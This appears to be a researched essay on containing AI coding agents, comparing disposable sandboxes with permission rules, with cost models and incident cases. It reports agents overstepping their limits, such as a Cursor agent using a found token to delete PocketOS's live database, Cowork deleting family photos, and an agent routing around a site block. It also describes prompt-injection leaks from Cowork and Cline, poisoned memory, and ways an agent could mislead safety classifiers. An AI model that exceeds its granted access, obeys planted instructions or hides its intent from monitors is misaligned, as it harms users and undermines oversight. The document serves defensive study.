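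Gomes and McPeak note in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a command like `python script.py` may be safe or unsafe depending on the script, so Cursor's classifier can open files in the project before deciding. This gives it information that Anthropic's classifier may lack, but text planted in those files can also reach it. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked.

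Neither Cursor nor OpenAI presents its classifier as a firm barrier. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* calls it "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behavior, but that testers found ways to mislead it. They add that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

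### Rules on tools and their arguments

Many agents act through *tools*, named functions that take inputs called arguments, such as "send an email to this address with this text". *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against a written policy. Each rule allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. Progent applies the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither.

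Suppose the agent fixing the tax bug has a tool called `push_branch`, whose two arguments set the branch and whether to force the push. A policy could allow the tool only when the branch is `tax-fix` and forcing is off. The agent's call has forcing on, so it matches no rule. Progent blocks the call and returns a message explaining why. The agent can then leave its messy changes as they are and push normally. Unlike the sandbox, this rule blocks the force push without blocking an ordinary one.

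Writing a new policy by hand for every task is impractical, so Progent has a language model write one from the user's request and update it as the agent learns more. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding tools to read email and post to Slack. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. One of the recent emails then turns out to contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

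Progent deals with this by treating updates that add permissions differently from those that remove them. Let *A(P)* be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. Progent applies a new policy *P′* automatically only if *A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*, which means that *P′* allows nothing that *P* didn't. It checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that *P′* allows and *P* does not. If it finds none, the update goes through. Otherwise, a person or a preset rule must approve it. Limiting the Slack posts therefore needs no approval, but adding an email-sending tool does, even if the planted instruction has caused the model to propose it. Progent's permissions last until an update removes them, though permissions can also be designed to expire during a task.

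Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of tasks with planted instructions, AgentDojo and ASB. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel and office work, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of their real tasks as before. In these runs, Progent approved every proposed expansion to imitate a careless user, so the low rates mostly reflect how well the model wrote the policies and are weak evidence of how well the solver's check works. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, and expansions made up only 6% of updates.

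*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete hand-written policies, and that a malicious tool result could lead the update mechanism to loosen those policies. The solver's check prevents such loosening only if whoever approves expansions rejects the bad ones. In the email example, the legitimate request for Slack access and the malicious request for email access both come from text in an email, and the solver classifies both as expansions.

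Rules on arguments also work only if the arguments show what a call will do. A coding agent's main tool is often the shell, whose single argument can be an entire script.

### Rules for browser agents

A browser agent is even harder to restrict in this way because its tools are clicks and keystrokes. A click at the same point on the screen may open an email on one page and delete it on another. Blocking addresses doesn't solve this either. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) forbade an agent to go directly to Hacker News, but the agent reached the site by searching for it and clicking on the result.

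ceLLMate checks the HTTP requests that the browser sends to a website's server, since a click that changes something on the site generally has to produce one. Each website publishes an *agent sitemap*, which translates requests into actions such as "view cart" or "place order". Suppose a user asks an agent to check out an Amazon cart if the total is under $50. A language model chooses the relevant rules from a ready-made set and fills in the limit, and the user confirms them. When the agent clicks the order button, ceLLMate identifies the request as an order, looks up the total on the page, and blocks the order unless it is under $50. An agent could still buy two carts at $49 each, so the system can also limit the number of orders.

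Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate's security by replacing the agent with scripts that attempted 12 attacks on the code-hosting site GitLab, such as deleting a project or adding an attacker's login key. ceLLMate blocked all 12 and made browsing 7.25% to 15% slower. Every attack needed an action that the chosen rules did not allow, so the test shows that ceLLMate can enforce its rules but not that the rules will be right. In a separate test, three leading models chose the right rules for at least 94% of tasks. On shopping tasks that also needed a value such as a spending limit, they got everything right 81% to 97% of the time. ceLLMate also relies on websites to publish sitemaps, but Meng and colleagues wrote GitLab's themselves.

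### Keeping components apart

Developers can also limit which parts of an agent influence one another. In many systems, one model reads the descriptions and data of every installed app together, so a malicious app can give it instructions about the others. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives each app its own process, model and memory. A central hub receives the user's request, plans which apps to use and, with the user's permission, passes messages between them in fixed formats. Ordinary programs handle these messages because, unlike a model, they can't be manipulated by instructions planted in the text.

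In one demonstration, a user compares fares from two ride apps, one of which is malicious and instructs the model to add $10 to the other's fare. The attack worked in a system where the apps shared a model. It failed in IsolateGPT because the instruction never reached the other app or the part of the system that compared the fares.

Wu, Roesner and colleagues then ran 1,598 attacks, of which 20.2% succeeded without isolation, while 7.6% reached a permission dialog with isolation, always with a warning. Those attacks would still need the user to grant permission, so approval fatigue matters here too, although a warning should help. Isolation added less than 30% to the running time for about three-quarters of the queries, and they found no loss of functionality.

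In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) got less favorable results for IsolateGPT when they compared it with their own system, SEAgent. On tasks that used several tools, IsolateGPT's success rate dropped by up to 34%, and it wrongly flagged up to 20% of harmless cases. Ji and colleagues had a competing design to promote, but the different results also suggest that the performance lost to isolation depends heavily on how much the tools need to work together.

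### Actions nobody listed

The main objection to restricting an agent is that someone has to write the rules before knowing what the agent will do. Anthropic reports that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often around restrictions nobody thought to write down. Lists of forbidden commands are especially weak. Rashidi cites a study that found ways around most of the real lists it tested.

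Defenders of restriction reply that a policy can follow Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, which means listing what the agent may do and blocking everything else. Nobody then has to anticipate every harmful command. A sandbox without network access blocks force pushes to a remote repository, and a policy that allows only ordinary pushes to one branch blocks force pushes along with any command nobody thought of.

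But real work also stops when it needs something that isn't on the list. ceLLMate, for example, gives an agent no access at all if the user says "purchase a coffee maker" without naming a shop. Such failures are safe in themselves, but Trębacz and colleagues found that frustrated users switch to full access or write rules that allow almost anything. Those users are then less protected than they would be under a looser policy that they kept.

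Blocking by default also does not prevent harmful uses of permitted actions. If the rules let an agent comment on GitLab, ceLLMate does not check the content of the comments. An agent with permission to edit the tax code can introduce a new bug while fixing the old one. Rashidi notes that agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% in one study, and that none of the access-control papers in his survey addressed the problem. He also found that every enforcement mechanism he reviewed assumes an honest policy author and does not address the author's mistakes.

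## How much damage can an agent do under each approach?

Rebuilding a machine can't retrieve a file that an agent has already sent elsewhere, and an agent restricted by rules can still misuse anything they allow. How much these gaps matter depends on what the agent can reach and how serious the damage would be.

### A simple model of expected loss

Divide the harm an agent could do into kinds of effect, such as deleting its workspace or leaking a file. For each kind *i*, let *pᵢ* be the probability that it happens during a task, and let *cᵢ* be its cost if it does. The expected loss per task is the sum over all the kinds:

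*L* = *p₁c₁* + *p₂c₂* + … + *pₙcₙ*

Each probability has to cover every cause of that effect. Anthropic groups the causes into users who maliciously or carelessly ask for something harmful, models that do harm nobody asked for, and outside attackers.

If an agent runs in a disposable environment, any damage it does inside that environment can be repaired with no more work than a rebuild, but damage outside is just as serious as it would otherwise be. Restricting the agent makes damage less likely, and rules out any damage the agent has no way to cause.

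Suppose that the agent fixing the tax bug has a file of real customer orders, which it needs to reproduce the bug, and that a settings file in the project holds a credential for the shop's live cloud database. The agent could delete its workspace, along with a day or two of unsaved work, or leak the customer file. It could also delete the database, as an agent reportedly did at a company called PocketOS. The last four columns of this table give the expected loss per task, and all the figures are invented.

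| Effect | Probability per task | Cost | No containment | Disposability | Restriction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted workspace | 1 in 500 | $2,000 | $4.00 | $0.04 | $4.00 | $0.04 |
| Leaked customer file | 1 in 20,000 | $200,000 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Deleted cloud database | 1 in 50,000 | $500,000 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | | | **$24.00** | **$20.04** | **$5.00** | **$1.04** |

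Under the disposable approach, the agent works on a throwaway machine with an open network, and a rebuild costs $20 of the developer's time. Under restriction, the agent works on the laptop and can contact only GitHub and a site for software packages, and the developer has removed the database credential from the project. The network rules make a leak ten times less likely, but the agent could still push the customer file to GitHub by mistake. They don't protect the workspace, which the agent must be able to change to do its job.

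With these numbers, restriction saves far more than disposability. Disposability saves more for a hobbyist with no customers or live database, because only the first row applies. It cuts the expected loss from $4 to 4 cents, while restriction doesn't cut it at all. Which approach saves more therefore depends mostly on how much of the possible damage lies outside the environment.

The damage also depends on how people behave once they feel safe. The table assumes that the developer keeps approval prompts on in every column, but people who use throwaway machines often turn them off, as Stapelberg does. Suppose the prompts would have stopped 13.6% of harmful commands, the share that Anthropic's paid testers refused. Turning them off multiplies each probability by 1/(1 − 0.136), or about 1.16. The expected loss on the throwaway machine then rises from $20.04 to about $23.20, nearly as high as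 the loss with prompts and no containment. For a developer who would refuse more than about one harmful command in six, moving to the throwaway machine and turning off the prompts would increase the expected loss, unless the developer also removed the database credential.

The average loss doesn't show whether one bad run could ruin the shop. A single run could do all three kinds of damage, so the blast radius is the total cost of every effect that remains possible. It is $702,000 with no containment and $700,020 with disposability. Restriction reduces it to $202,000 because the agent can no longer reach the database. Companies do use blast radius to make decisions. For example, Anthropic judged that of Claude Mythos Preview too high for a release in April 2026.

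Attackers are more likely to succeed if they can keep trying. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. A defense that only lowers the probability of success is therefore weaker against a persistent attacker, while removing the database credential protects the database no matter how many times the attacker tries.

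### Three designs from one company

The model leaves out the value of work a contained agent can't do. Anthropic's May 2026 account of its own products describes three designs for three groups of users and shows what the company gave up in each.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where code runs | A container on Anthropic's servers, new for each session | The user's own machine, inside an operating-system sandbox | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
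| What the agent can reach | Files in the container | It can read the machine's files and write in the project folder, with no network by default | The folder the user shares, and Claude's own settings folder |
| What is lost if it fails | The session's files | The contents of the project folder, or more if a command runs outside the sandbox | The contents of the shared folder |
| What usefulness is given up | A lasting workspace and access to the user's files | Uninterrupted work whenever a command needs the network or other folders | A quick start and access to the rest of the computer |

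The claude.ai container is the closest of the three to a purely disposable environment. Anthropic calls its blast radius minimal, "but so is the ceiling on what Claude can do". A developer who wanted the tax fix would have to upload the code and copy the result back by hand. The code never runs on the user's machine, so the most serious failure would be a program breaking out of its container and reaching Anthropic's servers or another customer's session. Most of Anthropic's work before launch was therefore ordinary server security, such as network settings and how its internal services identify one another.

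Claude Code's sandbox limits the agent's usefulness much less but leaves more risk. It can't restore a project folder that the agent has wrecked, so it doesn't reduce the loss in the first row of the invented table. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can also get a command run outside the sandbox.

Anthropic accepts this because most Claude Code users are developers who can read shell commands. In its usage data, experienced users approve commands automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They watch the overall direction of the work and step in when it goes wrong. This depends on users noticing problems, which Anthropic expects to get harder as agents write more ambitious commands and work in groups.

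Cowork began with the strictest boundary. The whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic therefore moved the part that calls the model onto the host, so Claude can still answer the user and help find the fault when the virtual machine fails. The code that Claude writes still runs inside the virtual machine, so Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal.

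It also moved the local *MCP servers*, programs that connect an agent to other software on the computer, out of the virtual machine. Some of them have to communicate with programs on the host, such as databases, and can't do so from inside it. This change seems to give up more protection, because an MCP server on the host runs outside the boundary, like any other program the user installs. Anthropic leaves it to a company's administrators to decide which ones to allow.

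Cowork's virtual machine does not protect the folder the user shares with it. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes how Nick Davidov asked Cowork to organize his wife's desktop shortly after the product launched in January 2026. He gave it permission to touch only temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder holding 15 years of family photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. Docker sells container software and has an interest in telling such stories, but Anthropic's own description would lead one to expect this kind of loss. Rebuilding the virtual machine would not restore the photos, because the shared folder is on the host. Sharing the folder in the mode that forbids deletion would have been a better defense.

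### Isolation also hides the agent

Many companies install *endpoint detection and response* software on employees' computers to watch running programs for signs of a break-in. When Anthropic offered Cowork to businesses, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside it. The boundary that contained Claude also blocked the monitoring, so Cowork appeared to the security software as a single opaque process.

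Anthropic's current remedy is to let administrators retrieve event logs afterward, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring. The logs may also not reveal a leak. Anthropic notes that if a planted instruction has led an agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorized request.

In the model, poor visibility can raise the cost of the failures that still happen. A shop can change a leaked password before anyone uses it if it learns of the leak within the hour, but after a month it may also have a break-in to deal with. The invented table uses a fixed cost for a leak, so it understates this drawback of isolation.

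### Two leaks that no rebuild could undo

In one exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee with a malicious prompt, and Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate for this prompt could be as low as about 80%, and the result is weak evidence about other prompts. Anthropic says a human contractor given these instructions would have done the same.

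Destroying the machine afterward would not have helped, because in a real attack the attacker would already have a working copy of the credentials. A copied key generally works from any computer until it expires or its owner cancels it. The employee would also need cloud access on the replacement machine, and might well put the same key on it.

A disposable machine would often not have held the employee's credentials. Cowork, for example, deliberately keeps the user's credentials in the host's password store, and they never enter the virtual machine. This protects them by restricting what the agent can reach, so it would work just as well on a machine that lasted for years. An agent whose job involves the cloud account still needs some credential for it, however often its machine is replaced.

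The prompt remained a hazard after the exercise. When Anthropic's staff shared it on Slack to discuss it, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

The second leak went through an address that Cowork's network rules allowed. An outside party reported to Anthropic that a malicious file in a user's shared folder could make Cowork give away the other files there. The file carried hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the files to Anthropic's servers with the attacker's key. The rules allowed those servers because Cowork can't function without them. The proxy that enforced the rules checked only where the data was going, and the files ended up in the attacker's account.

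The virtual machine worked as intended throughout, but deleting it would not have removed the attacker's copies. Anthropic fixed the problem with a stricter rule, enforced by a new proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy passes a request to Anthropic's servers only if the request carries that session's own token, so it rejects an attacker's key. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because the servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other program that uses Anthropic's service.

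Anthropic had treated its list of allowed addresses as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each address as permission to use every function available there. In the model's terms, the old rule had made a leak less likely, but its designers had reason to believe they had ruled this one out. Both leaks therefore count against disposability as a defense for secrets, and the second is also a reason not to assume that a restriction reduces the probability of a leak to zero. Anthropic found that the widely used isolation software in its products held up, but a proxy it had written itself failed.

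### The reported deletion of 48,000 files

A case from September 2026 favors disposable environments, if it happened as described. In *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, Antipov (2026) reports a developer's claim that Claude Code, running on Windows, deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds.

The project was software for analyzing historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer told the agent to copy the files it needed, make and test its repairs on the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first 10 of 11 repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", the copy of the project used for testing.

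The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new script that would delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 *junctions*, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk, in this case the live project. By the developer's own analysis, the script left the junctions intact but followed them and erased what they led to. It also damaged the folder where Git keeps the project's history. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents to restore them, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server.

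The mirror was meant to be a throwaway copy, but it was not separate from the original, so an instruction to work only on the copy did not help. A microVM with its own copy of the project and no folders shared with the host would have kept the two separate. The same script could then have destroyed everything it could find, and the developer would have lost only a few minutes and any work the agent had not yet sent out. The original project would have remained on the host even without a remote backup. In a virtual machine that shares the project folder with the host, like Stapelberg's, the script could still have deleted the originals.

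A restriction could also have prevented the loss. If the operating system had let the agent write only inside the mirror, and had followed each junction before checking the path, it would have refused the deletions in the live project. Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not run on Windows without WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux programs. Requiring approval would probably have been a weaker defense, because the task called for a cleanup script and the developer would have had to notice that this one treated junctions like ordinary folders. Once running, the script deleted more than 450 live files a second, which left little time to interrupt it.

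The evidence for the incident is thin. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says Claude Code "allegedly" deleted the files and traces the story to a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Coverage by other outlets adds little independent support. InternetUA bases its account on another TechRadar article, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026), and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* also credits TechRadar. Antipov links to the Reddit post but says nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) gives the same warning seven weeks later.

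Even the precise figure is uncertain. The script's log counted 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer took the remaining 48,218 to be live files. The mechanism is believable, though, because following a link by mistake is an old and common error in scripts that delete folders. Docker describes a related mistake from November 2025. Claude Code had accidentally created a folder named `~`, which is also the shell's shorthand for the user's home directory. When it later tried to delete the folder, the shell interpreted `~` as the shorthand, so the command targeted the home directory instead.

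There is better evidence for a deletion in November 2026, because the victim described it publicly under his own name. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. Cross writes that he had asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old notes and found the files gone when he came back from lunch. He recovered them from Dropbox, which had kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them. It is not publicly known which Claude model he used or how it got access to his files.

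These reports can't be used to estimate the probabilities in the model, because people publish the runs that go wrong and nobody has counted the uneventful ones. They are more useful for estimating the size of the losses. Baude lost little because an earlier copy existed somewhere the agent couldn't write. The Windows developer's loss was large, by his account, because the agent could reach both his only current copy and its history.

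## What survives when the environment is destroyed?

William Baude recovered his lecture notes because Dropbox held copies that his agent couldn't reach. Damage to systems outside the agent's machine also remains after the machine is destroyed, so anyone who relies on disposable environments needs to know which effects of a run will last.

### Five kinds of lasting effect

One test is to imagine erasing the machine now and ask whether the rest of the world would be the same as if the agent had never run. After a useful run it would not be, because the tax fix should still be on GitHub. The operator wants that fix to be the only difference. Other differences fall into five kinds, and each needs its own version of the test.

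| What survives | Example from the tax bug | Question to ask before erasing the machine | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change on an outside service | The agent deletes orders from the live database | Did any outside service carry out a request from this machine? | An undo feature or backup at that service |
| Disclosed information | The agent posts the customer file to a public page | Could anyone outside now have a copy? | None for the copy itself |
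| A copied credential | The database key appears in a public log | Would the key still work from another computer? | Cancel the key and issue a new one |
| Shared storage | The agent saves a tampered software package to a cache | Will another machine load something that this one wrote? | Clear the storage |
| Results or memory | The agent saves a planted instruction in its notes | Will the next session start with something from this one? | Review the notes, or delete them |

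A copied credential is also disclosed information, but it has a separate row because its owner can revoke it, which isn't possible with a list of customers' names and addresses.

Shared storage and memory are easy to overlook because the rebuild appears to succeed. The new machine starts from a clean image but then loads damaged data from them.

### PocketOS: a deleted volume

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was Cursor's, running Claude Opus 4.6.

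The database was on a volume at Railway, a cloud hosting company. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated, and nobody had told it to delete a database. It found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to send a single delete request for the volume to Railway's API, the interface that other programs use to control the service. The token was valid, so Railway's servers deleted the volume immediately.

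A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the API had no such delay. The token also gave much more access than the work required, because it covered everything in the user's account, across every workspace the user belonged to. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make that choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token that was too broad.

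Reports differ on whether the backups survived. Crane wrote that the request had deleted them too. According to a summary in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data, so the newest usable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab said that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site for every customer. Railway has a reputation to protect, but it also knows how its storage works, and the outcome supports its account. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement on April 27 that Railway had recovered the data.

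PocketOS still suffered in the meantime, because rental companies with customers at the desk could not use a backup that nobody could find. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion made through the API and began delaying the deletion of backups too. It also said it would review how it presents the different kinds of token. April 24 was a Friday, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon. That would have been enough time for Crane, who was writing about the deletion by the next day, but a company that closed for the weekend might not have noticed the deletion in time.

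### The same token on a throwaway machine

If the agent had been working in a microVM that PocketOS planned to delete an hour later, it could still have sent the same request with the same token, and Railway would have deleted the same volume. Railway's servers check whether the token is valid, regardless of what kind of machine sends it. Deleting the microVM afterward would not have restored the volume, and might have destroyed the best record of what the agent did.

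A disposable machine would have helped only if the token had not been on it. Abdelwahab describes a token in a configuration file on the user's machine. If that file was outside the repository, a fresh machine containing only a copy of the repository would not have had the token. Otherwise, the token would have been copied along with the code.

A narrower token might have prevented the deletion, depending on what it was limited to. Railway's project tokens apply to one project and can apply to only one environment within it. "Environment" here means a separate copy of the whole service, such as the live or test version. The table compares the possibilities, assuming Railway enforces these limits correctly.

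| What the agent has | Could it delete the live volume? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Account-wide token on the user's machine | Yes | This is what happened |
| Account-wide token on a throwaway machine | Yes | The token works from any machine |
| Project token for the test environment | No | The live volume is outside the token's reach |
| Project token for the live environment | Probably | The token limits where the agent can act, but apparently not what it can do there |
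| No token | No | Railway would reject the request |

The fourth row matters for agents that maintain a live service. Abdelwahab describes Railway's account, workspace and project tokens by where they apply. Only its OAuth system, which lets other companies' apps act for a user, offers detailed permissions. An agent that needs to restart the live database could therefore probably delete the volume even with the narrowest project token available. For that agent, the 48-hour delay is the better protection.

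Even in that row, the narrower token would have limited any damage to one project, whereas the account-wide token exposed every project the user could reach.

Railway now also sells disposable machines for agents. Its *Changelog #0308* (September 2026) announces isolated Linux virtual machines that a developer can destroy when a task is done. The developer can also connect one to an existing project's private network so that the agent can work with the project's databases. This is useful for something like the tax bug, which may be hard to reproduce without real orders. But an agent connected this way might need only a database password, not a Railway token, to damage a live database.

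### Build machines that last for one job

Software teams used short-lived machines long before they had coding agents. GitHub Actions, for example, automatically runs jobs such as testing new code or publishing a new version when something happens in a repository. Attacks on these jobs provide evidence about what destroying a machine achieves, because the attackers, like an agent in a disposable sandbox, were working on a machine that would be destroyed.

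GitHub runs each job on a new virtual machine, except on its smallest, single-processor option, which uses a container on a shared virtual machine. *Using GitHub-hosted runners* adds that GitHub automatically shuts the virtual machine down for good when the job finishes. This generally holds for GitHub's own machines, but projects can also supply their own, which may last much longer, so it may not hold for every victim of a large attack.

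According to GitHub's *Compromised runners*, an attacker who controls a runner, the temporary machine that runs a job, can copy the secrets the job uses, send out other data and, if the job has permission, change the repository. All three effects remain after GitHub discards the machine.

### tj-actions: secrets in the logs

In March 2025, attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, a free component that jobs use to identify changed files. More than 23,000 repositories used it, according to *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* by Gil, Hahami and colleagues. The altered version copied secrets from the build machine's memory into the job's log. GitHub keeps the log after the machine is gone so that developers can see what happened, and anyone can read it if the project is public.

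Most of the 23,000 repositories leaked nothing, often because they ran no job during the attack. The security company Endor Labs counted 218 that did leak secrets, according to SecurityWeek's *Impact, Root Cause of GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack Revealed*. GitGuardian, a company that searches for such leaks, found 603 leaked secrets. Of these, 466 (77%) were temporary tokens that GitHub creates for a single job and that expire when the job ends or after 24 hours.

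The other 137 included keys for Amazon's cloud and personal GitHub tokens, which can stay valid for much longer. GitGuardian tested the leaked secrets and could confirm only about 1% as valid, or roughly six. It takes this as a sign that the affected projects responded quickly. By then, 237 repositories had also deleted logs from the attack.

The damage was much smaller than it could have been because most of the tokens had expired and the owners had apparently canceled most of the others. Destroying the machines did little to limit the damage. The attackers also made their own work harder by printing the secrets in a log, which they then had to find and read. GitHub warns that an attacker who automates the theft can use a job's token while the job is still running.

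Gil and colleagues also found out how the attackers got in. On December 6, 2024, the attackers copied a personal token from a job at SpotBugs, another open-source project. They first used it about three months later. If the job ran on one of GitHub's own machines, GitHub had discarded that machine long before. The token helped them steal a second person's token, which let them tamper with a project called reviewdog. A job at tj-actions used reviewdog's code, and from that job they stole the token they needed to alter tj-actions. New machines at each project didn't stop the attackers, because they needed each machine only long enough to copy a credential.

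### A canceled key and a copied codebase

A separate security breach at Railway in October 2026 shows why disclosed information is harder to deal with than a copied credential. No agent misbehaved in this case. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), an attacker partly escaped from the isolated area where Railway builds a customer's software and read a credential from the underlying machine.

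The attacker got in at 07:28 UTC on October 20. Unusual requests triggered an alert at 13:58. At 17:28, ten hours after the break-in, Railway replaced the credential, which made the stolen copy useless.

But the attacker had already used it to download the code for many of Railway's own services. Railway didn't yet know this and, believing it had contained the attack, let customers start building software again. Cooper and colleagues write that the code gave the attacker a privileged view of how Railway works, which helped them find other weaknesses and move quickly between systems. Railway finally removed the attacker at 09:24 the next morning. That evening it canceled every user's session and token, but the attacker still knew what they had learned about Railway's systems.

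The attacker also obtained secret settings from up to 1.85% of customers' workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway believes the attacker wanted keys for AI services, which could be resold. Railway could cancel its own tokens, but a key for another company's service keeps working until that company or the customer cancels it. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports about $740,000 of unauthorized AI use.

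An agent that leaks a repository creates a similar problem. The shop can replace every key in it within an hour, but whoever has the code can keep looking for weaknesses in the website for years. For open-source code this hardly matters, because attackers could read it anyway.

### Cline: a cache between two jobs

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. In December 2025, its developers set up a job in which Claude read every new issue on GitHub and wrote a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account can post an issue, which is a bug report or request. Claude could run shell commands in this job, so a prompt injection in an issue could get it to run an attacker's code.

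The developers let the job running that code read the repository and write to issues, but gave it no access to the secrets for publishing new versions of Cline. Willison (2026) notes in *Clinejection* that this limited the damage a prompt injection could do directly. A different job, which published a test version every night, did have those secrets.

The two jobs shared a cache, a store of downloaded packages that GitHub keeps so that each new machine doesn't have to fetch them again. GitHub's *Dependency caching* explains that jobs share caches based on the branch they run on, not on what they are for. Tampered files from the issue job could therefore reach the fresh machine that ran the nightly release, which also held the publishing secrets. The shared cache created this risk even though each machine started clean and neither job had more direct access than it seemed to need.

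The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on January 1, 2026. After several attempts to reach the company, he published it on February 9 in *Clinejection*, under the name adnanthekhan. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company then removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. The management page it checked showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one.

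On February 17, someone used the exposed token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program, which was available for about eight hours. A report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* puts the program's usual downloads at about 90,000 a week, which would be roughly 4,300 in eight hours at an even rate. The unauthorized version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate but unrelated program, and changed nothing else, but whoever published it could have used the same token to distribute malware.

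Khan considers the issue job the most obvious way for the thief to have got the token, but this isn't certain. He found signs of tampering in the nightly release jobs from January 31 to February 3. If someone copied the token then, it still worked about two weeks after the machine it came from was destroyed. On February 10 he received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials. He passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced them all.

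The case involves most of the lasting effects in the first table. Tampered files in shared storage probably led to a copied credential, which allowed a change on an outside service. Thousands of developers may have downloaded the resulting release. Cline could withdraw it, but couldn't remove OpenClaw from their computers.

Short-lived machines did make the attack harder. Code in the issue job couldn't stay on the machine until the nightly release, so it had to go through storage that the release job would load. Cline responded by removing the issue job and no longer using the cache in jobs that hold publishing secrets. Khan had recommended avoiding the cache in those jobs because it's acceptable for a release to take a few minutes longer.

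GitHub later changed the rule for everyone, so that jobs outsiders can trigger may read the main branch's cache but not write to it, according to its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (June 2026). This slowed a few projects slightly, because certain jobs can no longer save packages for later. The change followed another attack of this type, against the software project TanStack in May, according to Hive Security.

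GitHub's fix makes disposable machines more useful by restricting what untrusted jobs can write. If those jobs can't write to anything that trusted jobs will load, discarding an untrusted machine also discards the tampered files. Anthropic's cloud sessions for Claude Code avoid much of the problem in a similar way, because the agent can't add anything to the saved disk that each session starts from. But a bad package in the developer's own setup script would still return in every session until the platform rebuilt the disk.

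### Poisoned memory

Agents also carry text from one session to the next. A project may contain a file of standing instructions, such as how to run the tests, which the agent reads whenever it starts. Some products also let an agent save notes about the user and earlier work. *Poisoned memory* is an injected instruction that has ended up in that file or those notes.

Suppose the malicious README in the tax example, instead of asking for keys, tells the agent to add a line to the project's instruction file telling future sessions to send error reports to a certain address. The agent adds the line and pushes it to GitHub along with a good tax fix. The developer destroys the machine. The next day, a new machine starts from a clean image, copies the repository and gives the agent the planted line as part of its instructions. This happens even if somebody has removed the malicious README by then.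 Rebuilding the machine every hour wouldn't help, because each new machine would load the same line.

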